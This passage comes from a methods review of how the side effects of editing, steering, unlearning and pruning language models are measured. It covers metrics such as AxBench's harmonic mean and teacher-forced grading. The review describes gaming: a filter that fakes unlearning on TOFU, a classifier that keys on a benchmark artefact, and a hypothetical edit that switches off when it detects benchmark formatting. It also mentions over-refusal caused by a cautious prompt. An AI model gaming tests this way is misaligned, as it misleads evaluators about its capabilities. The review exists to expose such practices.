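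Weighting the eleven metrics equally is arbitrary, since few developers care equally about mathematics and social bias. The researchers tested this choice by drawing a million random sets of weights, and prompting remained undominated in more than 99.8% of them on both models. When they drew weights that favoured only a few metrics, prompting remained undominated in 89% of sets on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. The result therefore hardly depends on equal weights, but a developer with one overriding concern would be better served by that metric's own curve.

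There are better reasons to be cautious about applying the result to safety edits. The models were Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, released in 2024 and small by current standards. The edits made them mention particular topics, and the prompting instructions asked for the topic even where it didn't fit the question, so the task itself required some loss of relevance. Prompting also did badly in Stickland and colleagues' safety test, where the cautious system prompt lowered the MT-Bench score by three points because the model refused too many harmless requests.

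SteerScope's results in other languages are a more direct warning. The researchers chose each method's strength with English prompts, then tested it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows four methods on the smaller model, with changes in points out of 2:

| Method | Concept gain: English | Others | Relevance loss: English | Others | Fluency loss: English | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
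| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| HyperSteer (a second network writes the vector) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| DiffMean (a difference of averages) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

HyperSteer and DiffMean had the same target effect in every language, but relevance and fluency fell at least twice as much in other languages as in English. A developer who checked only the target effect in Korean would have missed these losses. Of the 13 methods with a clear effect in English, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages and 9 lost more fluency. On the larger model, most methods also lost more relevance outside English, but the extra loss of fluency was usually smaller.

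### The harmonic mean in AxBench

To rank methods or choose a strength automatically, researchers often combine the target effect and the damage into one score. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, have a judge model grade each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept, relates to the instruction and reads fluently. They then take the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

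The harmonic mean of grades 2, 2 and 1 is 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, compared with an ordinary average of 1.67. If any grade is zero, the combined score is zero. Fluent text that ignores the request therefore scores zero, even if its other two grades are 2. An ordinary average would give it 1.33.

Taking the harmonic mean of each reply's grades and then averaging across replies can give a very different score from averaging the grades first. Suppose all of a model's replies are fluent, but half express the concept and ignore the instruction, while the other half follow the instruction and leave out the concept. Every reply scores zero, so the average score is zero. Averaging the grades first would give 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2, even though no reply does both things.

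An undamaged model can also score zero. An unedited model usually doesn't mention the concept, so it scores about the same as one that writes gibberish. The score measures how useful the steering was, so a developer can't use it to measure how much of the model's ability survived the edit. It also covers only the three grades. A-PSR beats prompting on AxBench's score, but it loses that advantage once the other side effects in SteerScope are counted.

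The judge model's grades are noisy. Wu and colleagues checked them by having five people each grade 30 steered texts, and SteerScope relies on this check because it uses the same judge model. The judge's grades had a correlation of 0.58 with the human grades, about the same as the 0.57 between two people. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for one rater, but confirming a small difference between methods requires many replies.

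### A score for unlearning that subtracts chance

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, multiply forgetting by retained utility. They measure utility with MMLU and first subtract what guessing would earn on four-option questions:

utility = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

An accuracy of 55% gives 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4, so the model is 40% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. At or below 25%, utility is zero, and so is the combined score. For hazardous knowledge they apply the same correction to WMDP accuracy, and accuracy at the level of guessing counts as complete forgetting. Some invented results show how the score behaves:

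| Model | WMDP | MMLU | Forgetting | Utility | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 65% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Edit A | 25% | 55% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Edit B | 44% | 65% | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Edit C | 25% | 25% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A ruined model also "forgets" everything, so the score's main strength is that it gives Edit C a zero. In the researchers' results, two unlearned models scored 0.00, including one made with their new method. Those scores imply that the models' MMLU accuracy had dropped to about the level of guessing.

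Edits A and B have the same score, but most developers would prefer one to the other. A removed the hazardous knowledge and lost ten points of general knowledge, while B lost no general knowledge but kept much of the hazardous knowledge. The original model scored 0.28 without any edit. In the real tests, the four unedited models scored between 0.27 and 0.30, and the established method RMU left two of those scores unchanged. An unlearned model with a score of 0.30 may have barely changed, so the original's score has to appear beside it.

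### How an average hides a severe loss

Averages over many abilities have a simpler weakness. Suppose an evaluator measures two edits with eleven metrics, as SteerScope does:

| Loss in percentage points | Edit D | Edit E |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6 | 66 |
| Each of the other ten metrics | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 6 |

Edit E could have reduced the share of mathematics problems the model solves from 70% to 4%. If it also lowered the false refusal rate by 22 points, the average loss would fall to 4 points, and E would look better than D. SteerScope also reports each metric separately, and the methods rank differently on different metrics.

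Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) avoids this by judging an edit on its worst protected benchmark. With a limit of five points, Edit E would fail regardless of its other metrics. Ding and colleagues' FaithSteer-BENCH gives separate pass-or-fail verdicts on control, capability and robustness, so strong control can't compensate for lost capability. Under both rules, someone must set the limits before seeing the results.

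### Calibrating on the test's kind of text

A score can also improve because of how someone built the edit, chose its settings or graded it, even if no one was dishonest. Most of these practices are sensible in some contexts and mislead only when the evaluator treats the score as independent evidence.

Many pruning methods use sample text to decide which parts of a model matter, a step called calibration (unrelated to calibrated confidence). If the sample resembles the test text, the pruning protects what the test measures. *RAZOR* (2026), which prunes experts (blocks of a model that each process only some of the tokens), reports a possible case. After calibration on Wikipedia text, a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with half its experts removed had a perplexity of 4.831, which was lower (better) than the unpruned model's. Removing half the experts is unlikely to have made the model better at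 language. But the paper cautions that the evaluation inputs may have differed between versions, so the result suggests, but doesn't show, that the choice of calibration text improved the score.

Researchers could also choose the calibration sample that gives the best score. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (2023) pruned Vicuna-7B ten times, each time with a different sample from the same collection of news stories. Perplexity on Wikipedia text hardly varied, averaging 12.72 with a standard deviation of 0.18. Accuracy on the yes-or-no reading questions in BoolQ ranged from 57.0% to 71.6%, compared with about 62% for always answering "True". Someone who tried all ten samples and published only the best result could report 71.6% for a procedure that averages 66.7%. The study doesn't suggest that anyone has done this.

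Developers have good reason to calibrate on text like their users'. They then need to test on text from a different source, repeat the pruning with several calibration samples, and report the spread of results.

### Training an edit to keep its distance score low

Stickland and colleagues trained the model before steering it, so that steering would not affect its responses to ordinary requests. At most training steps, they added a random steering vector at a random strength and trained the model to reduce the KL divergence between its steered outputs and the original model's outputs on general questions. At the other steps, they left the vector out so that the model would also stay the same without steering. They then steered the trained model as usual.

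The training raised the steered model's MT-Bench score from 6.05 to 6.43 at strength 0.5. At 0.75, it raised the score from 4.67 to 5.17, and both kinds of attack succeeded exactly as often as they did without the training. This is a legitimate use of KL because the evidence comes from MT-Bench, which the training did not optimise. A low KL on the training questions would only have shown that the training had worked on those questions. Similarly, when an unlearning method minimises KL on the retain set, quoting that KL as proof of low collateral damage would be misleading, though these researchers didn't do so.

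They explain that steering still affects jailbreaks after the training because jailbreaks look unlike the general questions the model trained on. By the same reasoning, harmless prompts that look unlike those questions may also be unprotected from steering. To find this hidden damage, an evaluator should measure KL and task scores on other kinds of harmless prompts, such as a crime novelist's requests, long conversations or questions in Korean.

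### Fitting an edit to known questions

The evidence of edits that fit the test is much firmer. Thaker and colleagues built a deliberately crude example for TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. Their filter searches the question and the model's answer for the full name of any author the model should forget, and replaces the answer with a refusal if it finds one. It refused at least 99.7% of the forget questions and none of the retain questions, even though the underlying model had forgotten nothing.

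They also found an accidental case in an early version of ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forbidden prompts. Its developers trained the classifier on the benchmark questions. The testing software opened each prompt with a line naming the topic. Many of the harmless topics contained the word "college" and the hazardous ones did not, so the classifier learned to look for that word. Without the opening line, it was right 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing. In two other cases, researchers claimed success on the same questions they had trained on, although the dataset came with a separate test set.

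Splitting a benchmark at random doesn't fully solve this. Thaker and colleagues trained their classifier on the articles that WMDP supplies for unlearning, and it did no better than chance on the multiple-choice questions. When they trained it on half of the questions instead, it worked well on the other half. The two halves share a format and style, so this result is little evidence that the classifier would work on what users type.

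A filter for names can be a good safeguard in a product if the developer describes it as a filter. Training on past user requests is also reasonable when the test uses later ones. To check whether an edit works only on the test, an evaluator can remove the standard opening line, have someone else write new questions, and mix forbidden and harmless material in one prompt. Factual edits need a similar check. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that even leading methods often succeed through shortcuts, which can be exposed by negated questions and requests to check a fact.

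### Edits that act only on some prompts

Stickland and colleagues also tried conditional steering, using two detectors to pick out risky prompts. One detector, Llama Guard 2, classed every MT-Bench question as safe, so the model ran without steering on that benchmark. With that detector, the MT-Bench score would have been the same at any steering strength, including one that made the steered model produce gibberish.

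That fairly describes what most users would experience, and the design is meant to steer only when necessary. But MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so it can miss a detector's rare mistakes. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests and the steered model fails half of those, the edit causes 1 in 100 harmless requests to fail, which could be thousands a day in a busy product. The other detector, a simple probe on the model's activations, flagged 20% of the MT-Bench questions.

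When an edit switches on only for some prompts, an evaluator needs to measure how often it switches on for harmless prompts, especially those that sound dangerous, and how well the model works on harmless prompts when the edit is forced on. Activation capping needs the same two measurements, since it does nothing while the activations stay above its threshold.

Someone could also build an edit that switches itself off when it detects a benchmark, perhaps by the four lettered options. A deliberate version is only a possibility, though ECO's classifier came close to this by accident. Rewording the questions and changing their layout would expose the behaviour, whether deliberate or accidental.

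### Choosing the strength on the test questions

Every steering method needs a strength, which someone has to choose by looking at results. Reporting those same results as the final score tends to make the method look better than it is. Suppose 14 strengths are equally good, and each score has an independent random error with a standard error of one point. The highest of the 14 scores will be about 1.7 points too high on average. In practice the bias is usually smaller, because every setting is tested on the same questions and so the errors are partly shared.

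This practice is common, and researchers often disclose it. SteerScope chose one strength per method on the full set of English prompts and acknowledges that this may make the English results look better than they should. This choice doesn't affect its main curves, which show every strength. Stickland and colleagues picked one of two training recipes partly because it scored better on MT-Bench, which they also used for their results. Activation capping, described earlier, is another example.

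If there are enough questions, it is easy to choose the edit strength on one set and score it on another. Wu and colleagues use half of the instructions to choose the strength and the other half to score it. Ding and colleagues fix the strength on separate data and don't adjust it when they later test the model under harder conditions.

Raj shows how often a choice fails this kind of check. He steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal. For each, he chose the strength with the largest effect that stayed within a limit on lost accuracy. He used one set of questions from MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag, then froze the setting and tested it on new questions. A setting survived if the effect was still there and the losses on all three benchmarks stayed within the limit:

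| Limit on lost accuracy | Settings that survived |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 76.8% |

The effects on the old and new questions were closely correlated, at 0.945. Most of the failures at the 1-point limit therefore probably came from the accuracy test, and some may not reflect real damage. Raj requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit, so a strict limit needs a larger test. For example, if an edit changed the outcome of 5% of 1,500 questions, with equal gains and losses, the margin of error would be about 1.1 points, and the edit would fail a 1-point limit even with no loss of accuracy.

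New questions from the same benchmarks also can't show damage to other abilities. Raj tested on GSM8K and WikiText-2, which had not been used to choose the settings, and found that settings within the limits could still harm abilities outside the three benchmarks.

### Giving the model part of the answer

Grading can also make an edit look better than it is. Some locality tests use teacher forcing, which scores the model token by token and gives it the correct token before it predicts the next one, even if its own prediction was wrong. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* points out that this takes little compute because it needs only a single pass through the model. Teacher forcing is also the normal way to train a model and to compute perplexity. But users don't supply the answer with the question, so in actual use the model has to continue from its own tokens,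 including the wrong ones.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much the usual grading had inflated published results. They used edits to correct a model's wrong answers. Under the usual grading, the edits succeeded about 96% of the time. When Llama-2-7b-chat had to write its own answers, average success across six editing methods was 38.5%.

In a further experiment on Llama-3-8b, they varied the parts of the grading separately. Their results can be arranged as a sequence in which each row keeps the changes above it:

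| Grading | ROME | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt as in the edit, correct tokens supplied | 98.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Task instructions added to the prompt | 93.0% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 85.1% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| A judge gives no credit for partly right answers | 78.3% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

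GRACE scores highest of the three under the usual grading but almost never works under realistic conditions. ROME's score drops most with the last change, when the evaluator stops cutting each answer to the length of the correct one. Those cuts had hidden whatever followed. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st" and then added that the day ends at noon on April 2nd. Others repeated the right name over and over, which might not bother a reader but might cause problems for a program using the answer. Running the unedited model with the same stopping rule would show how much of this rambling came from the edits.

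Supplying the model with answer tokens (teacher forcing) hides collateral damage as well as failed edits. After 1,000 consecutive edits with WISE, Llama-3-8b had a locality score of 74.3% on unrelated questions under the usual teacher-forced grading, but only 10.4% when it had to write its own answers. Teacher forcing is fine for measuring how far a model's probabilities have moved on a fixed text. To support a claim that the model can still answer questions, the evaluator has to give it only the question, let it write until it stops, and grade everything it wrote.
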